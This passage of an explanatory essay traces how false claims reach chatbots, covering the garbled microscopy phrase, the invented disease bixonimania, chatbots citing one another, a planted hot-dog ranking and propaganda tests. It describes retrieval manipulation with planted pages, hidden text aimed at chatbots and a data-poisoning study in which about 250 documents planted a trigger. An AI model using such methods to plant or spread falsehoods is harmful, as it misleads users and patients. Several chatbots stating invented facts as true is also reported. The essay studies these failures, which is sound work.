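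Completing a passage is also imperfect evidence that a model was trained on it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models could learn to complete a target passage word for word from further training on texts chosen to avoid the usual test for overlap with it. The researchers chose those texts deliberately, so the experiments are a poor match for an accident in a web archive. But they do show that the models that reproduced the nonsense phrase could have picked it up from scattered fragments or other documents, such as the Iranian papers, rather than the scan itself.

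The most direct check would be to look for the garbled article in the Common Crawl snapshots that OpenAI used. Snoswell and colleagues report no such search, and they point out that the archive holds millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers outside large technology companies can process. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes the models' errors only as "possibly due to" contamination from Common Crawl.

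The method also requires a researcher to know the error before testing for it, and to know something about each model's training text to work out the source. It works only for errors that a model learned in training. Freethink suggests using it on Google's advice to put glue on pizza, which the news site 404 Media traced to a joke on Reddit. That advice came from a feature that summarises search results, so the model may never have learned the joke in training.

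### Chatbot or earlier paper

Machines passed this mistake back into the scientific record only if at least some authors got the phrase from a language model. Magazinov thought a model might have picked up the phrase from the 1959 article and written it into a text that members of an Iranian network of fraudsters then plagiarized in paper after paper.

The dates rule out a chatbot for the earliest papers. Those from 2017 and 2019 came before GPT-3, and the older models the Queensland team tested didn't produce the phrase. A reader of Retraction Watch found another example from 2020, in the web version of an abstract but not in the PDF. GPT-3 existed by the end of that year, though few people had access to it. Even the wastewater paper was already on PubPeer in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its authors probably didn't use a chatbot like ChatGPT, but they could have used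 an earlier rewriting or translation program, which other readers suggested as a possibility for the 2020 paper.

Chatbots may have played a part in the papers from 2023 onwards. According to Inc. Russia, a study of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts found that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. It would be surprising if none of the later authors had used a chatbot.

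It is less clear whether a chatbot would have given them this phrase. The Queensland team prompted the models with bacteriology from the 1950s, but most scientists ask for help with something else. In ordinary descriptions of laboratory methods, "scanning" is far more common than "vegetative". To use invented numbers, if a model's training text contained the correct phrase a million times and the wrong one a hundred times, and the model reproduced those proportions, it would write the wrong one about once in 10,000 mentions.

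That is rare, but with enough users it could still put the phrase into a few dozen papers. If so, those papers should come from all over the world, because people everywhere use the same chatbots. A translation error, or authors copying from each other, would better explain the concentration in Iran.

The Elsevier paper points the same way, if only weakly. A chatbot summarising the 2011 study would have had the correct term in front of it and would have had little reason to replace it with a very rare one. A Persian draft with a typing error would explain the change more easily. So would copying the sentence from another review that already had the mistake. (An author who asked a chatbot to write about the study from memory is harder to rule out.)

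Snoswell and colleagues say that the phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, and they call the case an example of AI systems amplifying errors. Their article has no yearly counts, and a rise in the number of papers containing the phrase wouldn't be enough to show that it became more frequent, since the total volume of research also grew. Their test does show copying, because the models continued a garbled passage with the same garbled words that the training text probably contained.

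A better test of the chatbot explanation would use ordinary sentences from recent papers on nanoparticles or cellulose, with the name of the microscope left out. The explanation would gain support if models filled the gap with "vegetative" more often than human authors do. Researchers could also have the same models translate the correct Persian term many times. The authors' drafts would show how the phrase got into individual papers, but the wastewater paper's corresponding author did not reply to Retraction Watch.

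### Why the phrase is hard to remove

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", meaning an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is almost impossible to remove. "Almost impossible" may be too strong for a single phrase, but every way of removing it has a drawback.

Correcting the source would mean fixing the text of two scans and then 22 papers from several publishers. Elsevier's first response shows that a publisher may not agree that there is a mistake. Even if every source were corrected, the archived copies and the models already trained on them would stay the same, and nobody would pay to retrain a model to remove one phrase.

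A keyword filter that deleted every document containing the phrase before training would also delete the articles that explain why the phrase is wrong, including the one by Snoswell and colleagues. A filter that looked only for the exact phrase would miss "vegetative electron microscope", and it might miss a scan in which a line break splits the words.

Keeping the explanations also has a drawback. The training loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, so even an article that mocks the phrase makes the next model assign it a higher probability. But a large model can probably also learn that the phrase tends to appear near words like "nonsense" and avoid it in a methods section. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger here.

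The coverage has also added errors. Retraction Watch mentioned that the Spanish newspaper El País had used the phrase in passing in 2023. ZME Science presented this as a sign of how far the damage had gone, writing that "even El País" had quoted the term. By 2026, Kiến Thức's Vietnamese article *AI tự bịa thuật ngữ* had turned this into several major news outlets printing the phrase while citing research. The same article dates the digitisation to the 1950s. Inc. Russia credits Retraction Watch with the Queensland team's discovery about language models. Nobody has traced who copied from whom, and people could have made all of these mistakes without a machine's help. Several readers of the original Retraction Watch article also misread it. They saw the picture of the 1959 page and complained that the journalists hadn't noticed the column break.

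The harm in this case is small, since a reader who knows microscopy can guess what the authors meant. Shing-hon Lau, a security specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Freethink that he worries more about computer code. A model that had learned faulty code could repeat the weakness in everything it helped to write, and its users might not notice.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on models newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so it is unknown whether current models still produce the phrase. Retellings from 2026, such as Vesti.bg's *Как една грешка от 50-те години измами най-модерния изкуствен интелект*, still give those two as the latest examples. A repeat would also be harder to interpret than the original. Models trained since the spring of 2025 have probably been trained on coverage of the phrase, some of which reproduces the passages that the Queensland team used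 as prompts. A new model might complete those passages with "electron microscopy" because it has memorized the news story, but write "scanning" every time a chemist asks for help with a paper.

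## An invented eye disease

Bixonimania is an eye disease that doesn't exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made it up in early 2024 and put it on the web to see whether chatbots would repeat it. They did within weeks. Her team coined the word and published the false claims on known dates, so a chatbot's answer about it is easier to trace than the microscopy phrase, which had two possible origins and no clear starting date.

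In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she lectures on how language models work, mostly to students in medicine and psychology. She wanted an example they could trace from a loose mention on the web to a chatbot's description of a full-blown disease. She reasoned that most models learn from Common Crawl, so whatever enters that archive will reappear in their answers. She expected universities and named researchers to count for more than companies as sources, so she invented a university and a researcher.

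### What the fake papers contained

The invented disease supposedly turns the eyelids pink and results from blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in Nature, describes two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, a website for studies that have not been peer reviewed.

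| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | A post about the disease appears on Medium |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT describe the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first fake paper, on machine learning, goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake paper, on a clinical trial, goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes a study that cites the trial paper |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts that study |
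| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the trial paper |

*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) describes software that recognises the disease in photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) describes a trial in which people spent up to twelve hours a day under a blue lamp for four weeks and their eyelids became 15% more pigmented.

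The authors are also invented. Osmanovic Thunström says that Google Translate turns the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, into "the Lying Loser". His listed employer, Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, does not exist, and neither does the city. The stated funding came from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in The Simpsons, "for its work in advanced trickery". The acknowledgements in the machine-learning paper include a professor at Starfleet Academy, for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. Osmanovic Thunström also meant the disease's name to warn doctors. The Indian broadcaster NDTV quotes her as telling Nature that "no eye condition would be called mania, that's a psychiatric term".

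Both papers also contain plain statements that something in them is invented, but these are harder to find than the news coverage suggests. NDTV reports that the papers started with statements such as "this entire paper is made up". That sentence is in the results of the machine-learning paper, about 900 words in. The name of the disease appears dozens of times before that paper's reference list, while only five remarks describe something as made up or fictional. Two of the five are about the disease itself, and one of those misspells "condition" as "conduction". The trial paper has three such remarks, all about the participants (for example, "fifty made-up individuals"), and never states outright that the disease is invented.

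The abstracts contain no admission, but they contain mistakes that a specialist ought to catch. Both give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The trial abstract refers to "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", but the scale, which classifies skin by its reaction to sunlight, runs from I to VI. The preprint server posted the trial paper two days after submission. It took ten days to approve *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, according to that paper's record page.

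### What the chatbots answered, and where they got it

Microsoft's Copilot was the first major chatbot to mention the disease, according to NDTV, and called it an "intriguing and relatively rare condition". On the same day, Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light causes it. Perplexity, a search service that answers in prose, said that it affects one person in 90,000. ChatGPT told users which symptoms to look out for. Smithsonian magazine dates the Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT answers to April 2024 and says that some of the users' questions named the disease, while others only described discolored eyelids and blue light.

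These dates practically rule out pretraining as the source of the early answers. The Medium post of 16 March was only a few weeks old, too new to have reached a released model through a web crawl. The chatbots must have found the claims by searching, unless users supplied them in their questions. Osmanovic Thunström's argument about Common Crawl therefore doesn't explain the early answers, although she also says in the interview that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet.

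The dates also limit which pages the chatbots could have used. The machine-learning paper was online for only the last five days of April, so an answer from earlier in the month could have drawn only on the blog. The trial paper contains the phrase "the intriguing phenomenon of bixonimania", which resembles Copilot's wording, but it appeared too late to be a source for any of the April answers. Copilot and Gemini may therefore never have had access to the papers' admissions.

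Perplexity's answer is the easiest to trace. The abstract of the machine-learning paper describes the disease as "affecting roughly 1 in 90,000 individuals", and a model is unlikely to arrive at that number by chance. The March post on Medium may have contained the same figure, since its title was "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", but the number would still have come from Osmanovic Thunström's team. Gemini's answer is also fairly good evidence, because the disease's name doesn't suggest blue light. Copilot's remark is weaker evidence, because a model could call any unfamiliar disease rare and intriguing without having read about it.

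Later answers could have come from training. In some of her tests, Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids without naming the disease. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and a plan to buy blue-light glasses. The chatbot then suggested a few more conditions before naming bixonimania. She doesn't date these conversations, but Scientific American and Smithsonian magazine describe chatbots naming the disease to users in 2025. By then, companies had had time to train new models on web pages from the spring of 2024. But the chatbots could still search the web, and neither publication reports whether anyone turned that off.

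### A citation in a medical journal

The disease also appeared in a study of real patients. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 people with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in Mullana, India. The peer-reviewed journal Cureus published their paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, in November 2024. In a paragraph on screen time, the paper describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". POM is periorbital melanosis, the medical term for dark circles. The same sentence says that further research on the mechanism is underway, and cites the trial paper.

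The claim about blue light is no stronger in Cureus than in the trial paper, whose abstract reports that the findings "suggest a causative role". The abstract ends by calling for further research into the mechanism, but the Cureus text describes that research as already under way, when nobody was doing any.

Everything else in the sentence could have come from the abstract, so whoever wrote it may not have read as far as the mention of made-up individuals. Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that the researchers hadn't read the paper, and NDTV takes it as a sign that they relied on AI-generated references. A chatbot could have suggested the paper to somebody looking for sources on blue light and dark circles, but an ordinary search for "Periorbital Hyperpigmentation" could also have found it, because those words are in the title. The mistake may have been purely human, like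 some of the errors in the microscopy papers.

The study's main results didn't depend on the invented disease. Patients with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time and those with severe ones averaged 6.6, though the severe group had only eleven patients. Bixonimania made the link between screen time and dark circles look better supported than it was. Cureus retracted the whole study sixteen months after publishing it.

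Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to present the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. If so, the journal amplified a false claim that came from the web. The idea is reasonable, but she doesn't compare chatbots' answers from before and after November 2024, and chatbots had already described the disease as real seven months before the citation existed.

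### After the experiment became public

NDTV reports that chatbots changed their answers about bixonimania after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public. When asked why Gemini had not initially filtered out the disease, a Google spokesperson said the results reflected the performance of an earlier model.

Newer models may well be more careful, but the changed answers don't show it, because the web had changed too. A search for the disease now brings up articles about the hoax, so even the Gemini of 2024 would probably get it right. Testing Google's explanation would mean giving the old and new models the same blog posts and papers, with none of the later coverage.

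The preprint server took down both papers. Its notice for *Bixonimania* gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason, and the paper's title now begins with "Withdrawn". For almost two years before that, readers had to reach the methods section to find a plain warning.

All of this happened because Osmanovic Thunström announced that she had planted a false disease. Someone who had done so to sell glasses would have kept it secret.

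### How a claim loses its warning

The false claim and the admission that it was false were in the same paper, but only the claim spread. The two can become separated at several points, the simplest of which doesn't involve AI. The preprint server's record page shows the abstract of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* but not the rest of the paper, so a crawler, search engine or researcher that takes the text from there gets the figure of one in 90,000 and none of the admissions.

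Retrieval can cut the text down further. Search software often gives a model short extracts, chosen because they resemble the question. If somebody asks how common bixonimania is, the software is more likely to select the sentence with the number than the remark in the results that the accuracy is impressive given that the paper is made up. A model that receives the entire paper has a better chance of recognizing that it is fake. ChatGPT marked Roose's moon prize as untrue, although that claim was much less plausible than a rare eye disease.

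The position of the warning matters in pretraining for a different reason. An admission 900 words into a paper comes too late to influence the model's predictions for the first 900 words. On those words, the model learns to continue a text about a rare disease. The admission is then one more sentence to predict, and the training procedure doesn't go back to mark the earlier sentences as false.

Putting the warning first helps, but perhaps not much. The model could learn that such claims follow a notice that the text is fiction. But a user who asks about pink eyelids doesn't type that notice, and the model may repeat some of what it learned about the disease without it.

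A negation inside the sentence works differently from a separate disclaimer. Suppose ten documents each contain the sentence "Bixonimania is real", followed by a sentence stating that the document is false. A model that only copied frequencies would still continue "Bixonimania is" with "real" every time. If five of the documents contained "Bixonimania is fake" instead, the probability of "real" would fall to 50%. Actual models use far more context than those two words, so they may do better than this. Still, the example shows why "this disease does not exist" is safer to publish than a description of the disease with a disclaimer underneath.

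Researchers can measure how much of a warning survives training by training copies of one model on the same invented claims in different forms: with no warning, with a warning at the start or the end, with a warning next to every claim, and with the negation built into the sentence. They then question each copy without showing it the documents. They can also show the documents to a copy that wasn't trained on them. If that copy recognises the claims as false but the trained copies repeat them as true, the warning was clear enough to understand but was lost in training.

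Such experiments also have limits. They usually give a finished model many documents about the same few claims, whereas in ordinary training a claim might appear on only a handful of pages among trillions of tokens. A model may also repeat a claim when asked about it directly but ignore it elsewhere, for example when a user describes symptoms, so the test questions need to include cases where the claim is relevant but not mentioned.

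### How few pages a rare subject needs

Osmanovic Thunström had doubted that the experiment would work, because she had planted so few mentions of bixonimania and hadn't run a campaign. A few were enough for retrieval because almost nobody else had used the word, and a search for it would find her team's pages and little else. Four false pages about conjunctivitis would have had to compete with thousands of accurate ones. Her symptom tests fit this explanation, since the chatbots went through the well-known conditions first and reached bixonimania only when she had excluded them.

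The share of documents that make a false claim also matters in training, but only if the model has learned something about the subject. If f documents make the claim and t documents contradict it, the false share is f/(f + t). Four false documents have a share of 100% if nothing contradicts them, and 0.04% if 9,996 accurate documents do. Because recall depends on repetition, four documents may be too few for the model to learn anything from them.

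In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment on how many planted documents it takes to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. About 250 were enough, and the number stayed roughly the same for models of different sizes, even though the larger ones had trained on much more ordinary text.

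That result applies to bixonimania only in part. An invented disease name resembles a trigger phrase because hardly any text outside the planted documents mentions it. But the researchers tested whether a model would produce gibberish after a particular phrase, which is different from accepting that a disease exists and suggesting it to someone with sore eyes. Their 250 documents also far outnumber Osmanovic Thunström's four, so the experiment gives no reason to think that those four texts could have taught a model the disease by themselves. Copies, citations or chatbot answers that people posted online would have had to add to them.

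The fake papers also made the disease look more widely studied than it was. The reference list of *Bixonimania* includes three earlier articles with the disease in their titles, one of them supposedly from the Journal of Cosmetic Dermatology. Since the disease had only just been invented, these articles must be fake too. A reader or model that judged the disease by the number of sources would mistake one team's inventions for a small research field.

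### The ethics of planting false papers

The case for the experiment is that it tested the chatbots people actually use, under normal conditions. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she had consulted physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. Pink eyelids are also a fairly mild complaint. Alex Ruani, a misinformation researcher at University College London who was not involved, told Nature that the experiment was "a master class on how mis- and disinformation operates".

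Still, it carried some medical risk. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* claims that doctors often confuse the disease with conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. Someone with an infected eye who got this from a chatbot might buy the glasses and wait. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine reports that this happened to anyone, but it would be hard to find out.

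The damage to the scientific record is easier to see. Banchhor and colleagues lost a study of 250 real patients because they were careless with one reference. Neither they nor the editors and reviewers at Cureus had agreed to take part in an experiment, although catching such a reference is arguably the editors' and reviewers' job.

Joke conditions had appeared in serious medical journals before. Retraction Watch (2025) reported on a case study in the journal Medicine about a man whose heart was in his abdomen, a condition called "ectopia cordis interna". A satirical paper from 2015 had described a condition with the same name, and research-fraud investigators believed that the case study had plagiarized its images. Medicine retracted the case study a week after Retraction Watch's first article, along with five other papers by some of the same authors. So anyone who publishes a fake disease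 should expect somebody to present it as real.

A safer version of the experiment would put the fake pages in a private search index and connect a model to it. Nobody outside the laboratory could then cite them, but the test would no longer include the companies' own search systems or their choice of training text. If the pages have to be public, the researcher could at least tell the preprint server in advance, watch for citations and set a date for taking the papers down. A test of training needs the pages to stay online long enough for crawlers to collect them, which might take a few months, but the trial paper was online for 23 months.

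## Chatbots that cite one another

The chatbots that described bixonimania were repeating something a person had made up. In a few other cases, the page that misled a chatbot contained another chatbot's words. Chatbots with web search often list their sources, so reporters could trace these errors through the links.

### A joke, then Bard, then Bing

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023. A user named Juan Buis asked Bard when Google, which is known for closing its own products, would shut it down. Bard answered that it had already been shut down that same day, "after less than six months since its launch", because too few people had adopted it.

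Buis posted the answer on Twitter, and the journalist Sean Endicott reported it in *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (Windows Central, 2023). By the next morning, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was telling people that Bard had shut down, citing Endicott's article as evidence.

The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) traces Bard's answer to a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Someone there had joked about Google closing Bard, and someone else had used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the closure, so the chain may include three chatbots. Windows Central mentions only the joke, which said Bard would close within a year. That doesn't explain why Bard gave an exact date and a reason. The fake coverage could easily have contained both, but neither article reproduces it, and Bard may have made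 up the details.

The text passed through three hands, and two of the three steps involved a misreading:

1. **Hacker News to Bard.** Bard treated a joke about the future as a report of something that had happened.
2. **Bard to the press.** There was no misreading here. Buis and Endicott quoted the answer accurately, and Endicott's headline called it a mistake.
3. **The press to Bing.** Bing dropped the attribution. An article reporting that a chatbot had wrongly announced a closure became evidence of the closure.

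The article's text may help explain the third step. It quotes Bard's sentence "Google Bard is already shut down" in full, and that sentence is probably the closest match on the page to the question of whether Bard has shut down. If Bing's software passed only the best-matching extracts to the model, the model may never have received the headline. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether that happened.

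All of this took about a day, far too little time for Microsoft to train a model on the article and release it, so the error reached Bing by retrieval alone. The error changed at the first step, from a prediction to a dated event, and Bing then copied the date. The evidence is a few people's exchanges with each chatbot, so it can't show whether the error also became more frequent.

The AI Incident Database groups this case with another, in which Bing quoted COVID disinformation written by ChatGPT. The entry's title calls the ChatGPT text an "example" of disinformation, so Bing may have lost the context in much the same way.

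### An encyclopedia written by a model

It took a joke, a tweet and a journalist for Bing to repeat Bard's mistake. Mistakes can now take a shorter path through Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by a language model, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched in October 2025. It had more than six million articles by mid-January 2026, according to EDMO, a European body that studies disinformation. Any of these articles can turn up in another chatbot's search results.

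The Guardian tested this in January 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (Muntinga, 2026). The reporters asked more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Particle.news' *Tests Show ChatGPT’s GPT-5.2 Citing xAI’s AI‑Written Grokipedia on Niche Topics*. The citations appeared in answers on topics such as pay in the Basij, an Iranian paramilitary force, and the ownership and links of the phone company MTN-Irancell. ChatGPT also cited Grokipedia when asked about the British historian Sir Richard Evans, and repeated claims that the Guardian had already debunked. Dataconomy reports that Anthropic's Claude also cites Grokipedia in some answers.

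OpenAI replied that it "aims to draw from a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and that it uses safety filters to limit harmful links. This doesn't fully address the complaint, because a filter for harmful links isn't designed to block a harmless page that gets a historian's career wrong.

Grokipedia may also broaden a chatbot's sources less than it seems to. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that its articles often come almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that Grokipedia's sourcing is worse where the two differ. An answer that cites both encyclopedias can appear to have two independent sources when Grokipedia has copied Wikipedia.

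In the Guardian's test, ChatGPT linked to a Grokipedia page that a model had written, which shows that one model's text had reached another. Nobody could show this in Roose's case. The reporters picked the subjects, so the result doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The nine citations may have come from fewer than nine answers, and they didn't necessarily introduce errors.

It's less clear where the false claims began. The model that writes Grokipedia may have invented them or taken them from a website that a person wrote. Someone could find out by comparing each entry with its listed sources and with the Wikipedia article from the same week.

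### One page about hot dogs

A single false source can mislead a chatbot, as BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed in February 2026. He spent twenty minutes writing an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. The others on the list were either invented or colleagues who had given permission. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, as were AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results. Claude did not repeat it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

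A person wrote this page, so the test shows chatbots relying on a single source rather than copying one another. Futurism explains that the models' training data contained nothing on the subject, so the chatbots searched the live web, where the page had very little competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for the topic is a flat line.

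In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a second fake page, which ranked traffic police by their skill with hula hoops. During the recording, the interviewer typed "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" into Google, and the AI Overview named a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who doesn't exist. Her search used almost the exact words of the page, which made it easy to find, but the claim still reached someone other than Germain.

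Companies use the same trick to sell things. Germain refers to a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and in about 44% of cases it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He also found that answers about a medical product drew on a fake study the company had put online.

On 15 May 2026, Google reworded its spam policies so that the definition of spam includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policies "may rank lower in results or not appear in results at all". eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the change with the BBC test. Google says it only clarified rules that it already enforced, and PPC Land (2026) agrees that the update adds no new rules. The policies also forbid white text on a white background, which is roughly how Roose hid his instructions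 to chatbots.

These rules target people who set out to deceive or manipulate a search engine. They wouldn't have stopped the Bard error, because the Hacker News users were joking among themselves and Endicott reported honestly. They also apply only to Google's own search, so a page Google has demoted can still reach a chatbot that uses a different index.

Grokipedia is a harder case because Google's policies cover sites that generate many pages with AI only if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings and the pages offer little to readers. xAI could reasonably argue that it is trying to write an encyclopedia.

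### Tests with propaganda and fresh rumors

People reported all of these cases because something had gone wrong. A test gives a fairer picture if its questions are chosen before anyone sees the answers. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. They put these questions to popular chatbots and search engines.

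One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. Every chatbot and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. Across all the questions, chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time on average.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, using a narrower definition of failure. An AI answer failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

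The scoring favors search engines because one accurate link among several bad ones counts as a success, even if the reader clicks on a bad one. The chatbots' lead is therefore more impressive than it looks, and the summaries' deficit may partly result from the scoring.

The summaries also varied a lot by search engine. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the story. Bing's appeared for fewer than 15 and usually didn't debunk it, though that is a small sample. DuckDuckGo's fell between the two in both how often they appeared and how often they debunked the story.

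AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines listed them, so the chatbots probably did better more because of how they used the pages than because they found better ones. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, for instance, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually do even better if the user asks them to look at the evidence again. The summaries above search results may do worse because they get only one quick attempt, but NPR didn't test that.

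Google disputed the method, arguing that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The test also used only English. NPR mentions a study in Nature in which models gave more favorable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese.

*Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* (Sankaran, 2024) describes an older NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots repeated false Russian stories in about a third of their answers. One of the audit's three types of question came from a pretend user who openly wanted disinformation, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the test above. Chatbots may well have improved since 2024, but comparing the two sets of figures can't show by how much.

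The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in the same month as NPR. It asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. It asked both before and after publishing its own articles on the claims, and received misinformation at both stages.

The timing explains part of the difference. NewsGuard had already prepared fact checks of the stories in NPR's test, some of which were months old. Full Fact asked some of its questions before it had published its own fact check, when a search might have found little besides the rumor. But chatbots still gave wrong answers after the fact check was published, so a correction isn't always enough to prevent them.

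Full Fact was also running a more systematic test that summer. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks from mid-July, when researchers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day, for a total of about 7,700 answers if they never missed a day. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right and resisted entrenched falsehoods, but had more trouble with facts that had changed. In mid-September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Pages naming Starmer as prime minister were accurate when written, so a check for reliable sources would have let them through.

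One of Gemini's errors had no source. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The result, 12,210, wrongly includes the arrivals on 1 August. No official table contains that number, but if someone pastes it into an article, another chatbot can cite that article.

### Why obscure falsehoods get through

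The Guardian's test and NPR's are more consistent than they first appear. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on subjects that few people write about, but not on the January 6 attack on the US Capitol or on HIV/AIDS, where the encyclopedia's errors had been widely reported.

A little arithmetic shows why coverage matters. Suppose that a share s of the pages on some question are false, and that a chatbot reads k of them, picked at random. The chance that it reads only false pages is

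s × s × … × s (k times) = s^k

If half the pages are false and the chatbot reads five, the chance that all five are false is 1/32, or about 3%. Reading more pages lowers this chance only if a true page exists. At first, the only page about Germain's championship was his own, so the share of false pages, s, was 1, and the chance was 100% regardless of k, the number of pages read.

The formula is too optimistic in some ways. Search engines don't pick pages at random, and pages that copy from each other tend to share the same errors. A chatbot that finds one accurate page among four false ones still has to choose the accurate one.

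Coverage also helps in other ways. A fact check of a famous falsehood usually repeats the claim to reject it, so a search for the claim brings up the rejection. The model has also learned a good deal about HIV in training and can detect when a page contradicts that information, but it has probably learned very little about the pay of the Basij.

NPR's three-quarters figure comes from a test that could include only stories somebody had already checked, because the researchers needed to know the right answer. The test leaves out falsehoods that nobody has noticed, which are likely to be harder to reject. Search can sometimes help with these, though. Caulfield told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish, and a chatbot found the debunking and summarised it in a language he could read.

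### How the answers were corrected

Bing soon stopped repeating the shutdown story. Endicott followed its answers in a second article, Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake news* (2023). After about a day the chatbot would no longer comment on the subject, and later it answered correctly that Bard was still running. The Verge noticed a change while writing its own story. The chatbot's refusal to comment suggests that Microsoft intervened, though new articles about the mistake may also have improved the search results.

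Bing cited the same article for the correct answer as for the wrong one. It explained that Bard's error was "due to Bard sourcing information from the web", a phrase that appears word for word in Endicott's original report. So the article had already contained the information Bing needed, and Endicott had nothing in it to correct. Among the sources for the correct answer, a copy of his article on Microsoft's news site MSN came first and the original came fifth, so a user counting links would have counted the same report twice.

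Companies can also deal with a bad answer directly. Microsoft no longer shows a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent it, and Google has updated some of its responses. Gizmodo reports that in January 2026 Google withdrew some AI Overviews for liver-related searches after the Guardian found inaccurate health information in them. This approach is quick, but it may fix only the answers people complained about, and other chatbots can still find the misleading page. Repeating NPR's questions on the same services today would also partly measure these fixes, so the next test needs new falsehoods.

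Reporting on an error creates more pages that contain it. After Germain's story appeared, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that named her the winner of a later hot dog contest, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He suspects that his BBC article and a few blog posts helped him, because they repeated the claim while explaining that it was untrue. But his page was also older than hers, and nobody has tried the experiment with and without the news coverage.

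If he is right, corrections have the same weakness as the disclaimers in the bixonimania papers. Endicott's original headline began with the false claim and ended with "in obvious mistake", and his update to the article repeated the claim, this time attributing it to Bing. "Google's Bard is still running" would have been a duller headline, but no part of it could have led a chatbot to report a shutdown.

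## When most sources are wrong

The invented eye disease and the hot dog championship got into chatbots' answers because hardly any pages contradicted them. A well-covered subject can go wrong in a different way, when there are plenty of texts and most of them are mistaken. After a country changes its prime minister, for instance, years of articles still name the old one. A false claim that most of the available texts state as true is a majority falsehood, and there is a short argument that pretraining can't catch one:

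1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its training text.
2. If most texts on some matter state a falsehood, the model predicts them best by stating it too.
3. Nothing in the training loss compares the text with the world.
4. So pretraining has no built-in check against a majority falsehood.

The ten sentences about the bridge support the second and third premises on a small scale, since the loss was lowest when the model matched the proportions in the text, regardless of which year was correct. Most people who reply to the argument accept this and look elsewhere for a check on errors, either in the patterns of the text or in what developers do after pretraining.

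### Which texts make up the majority

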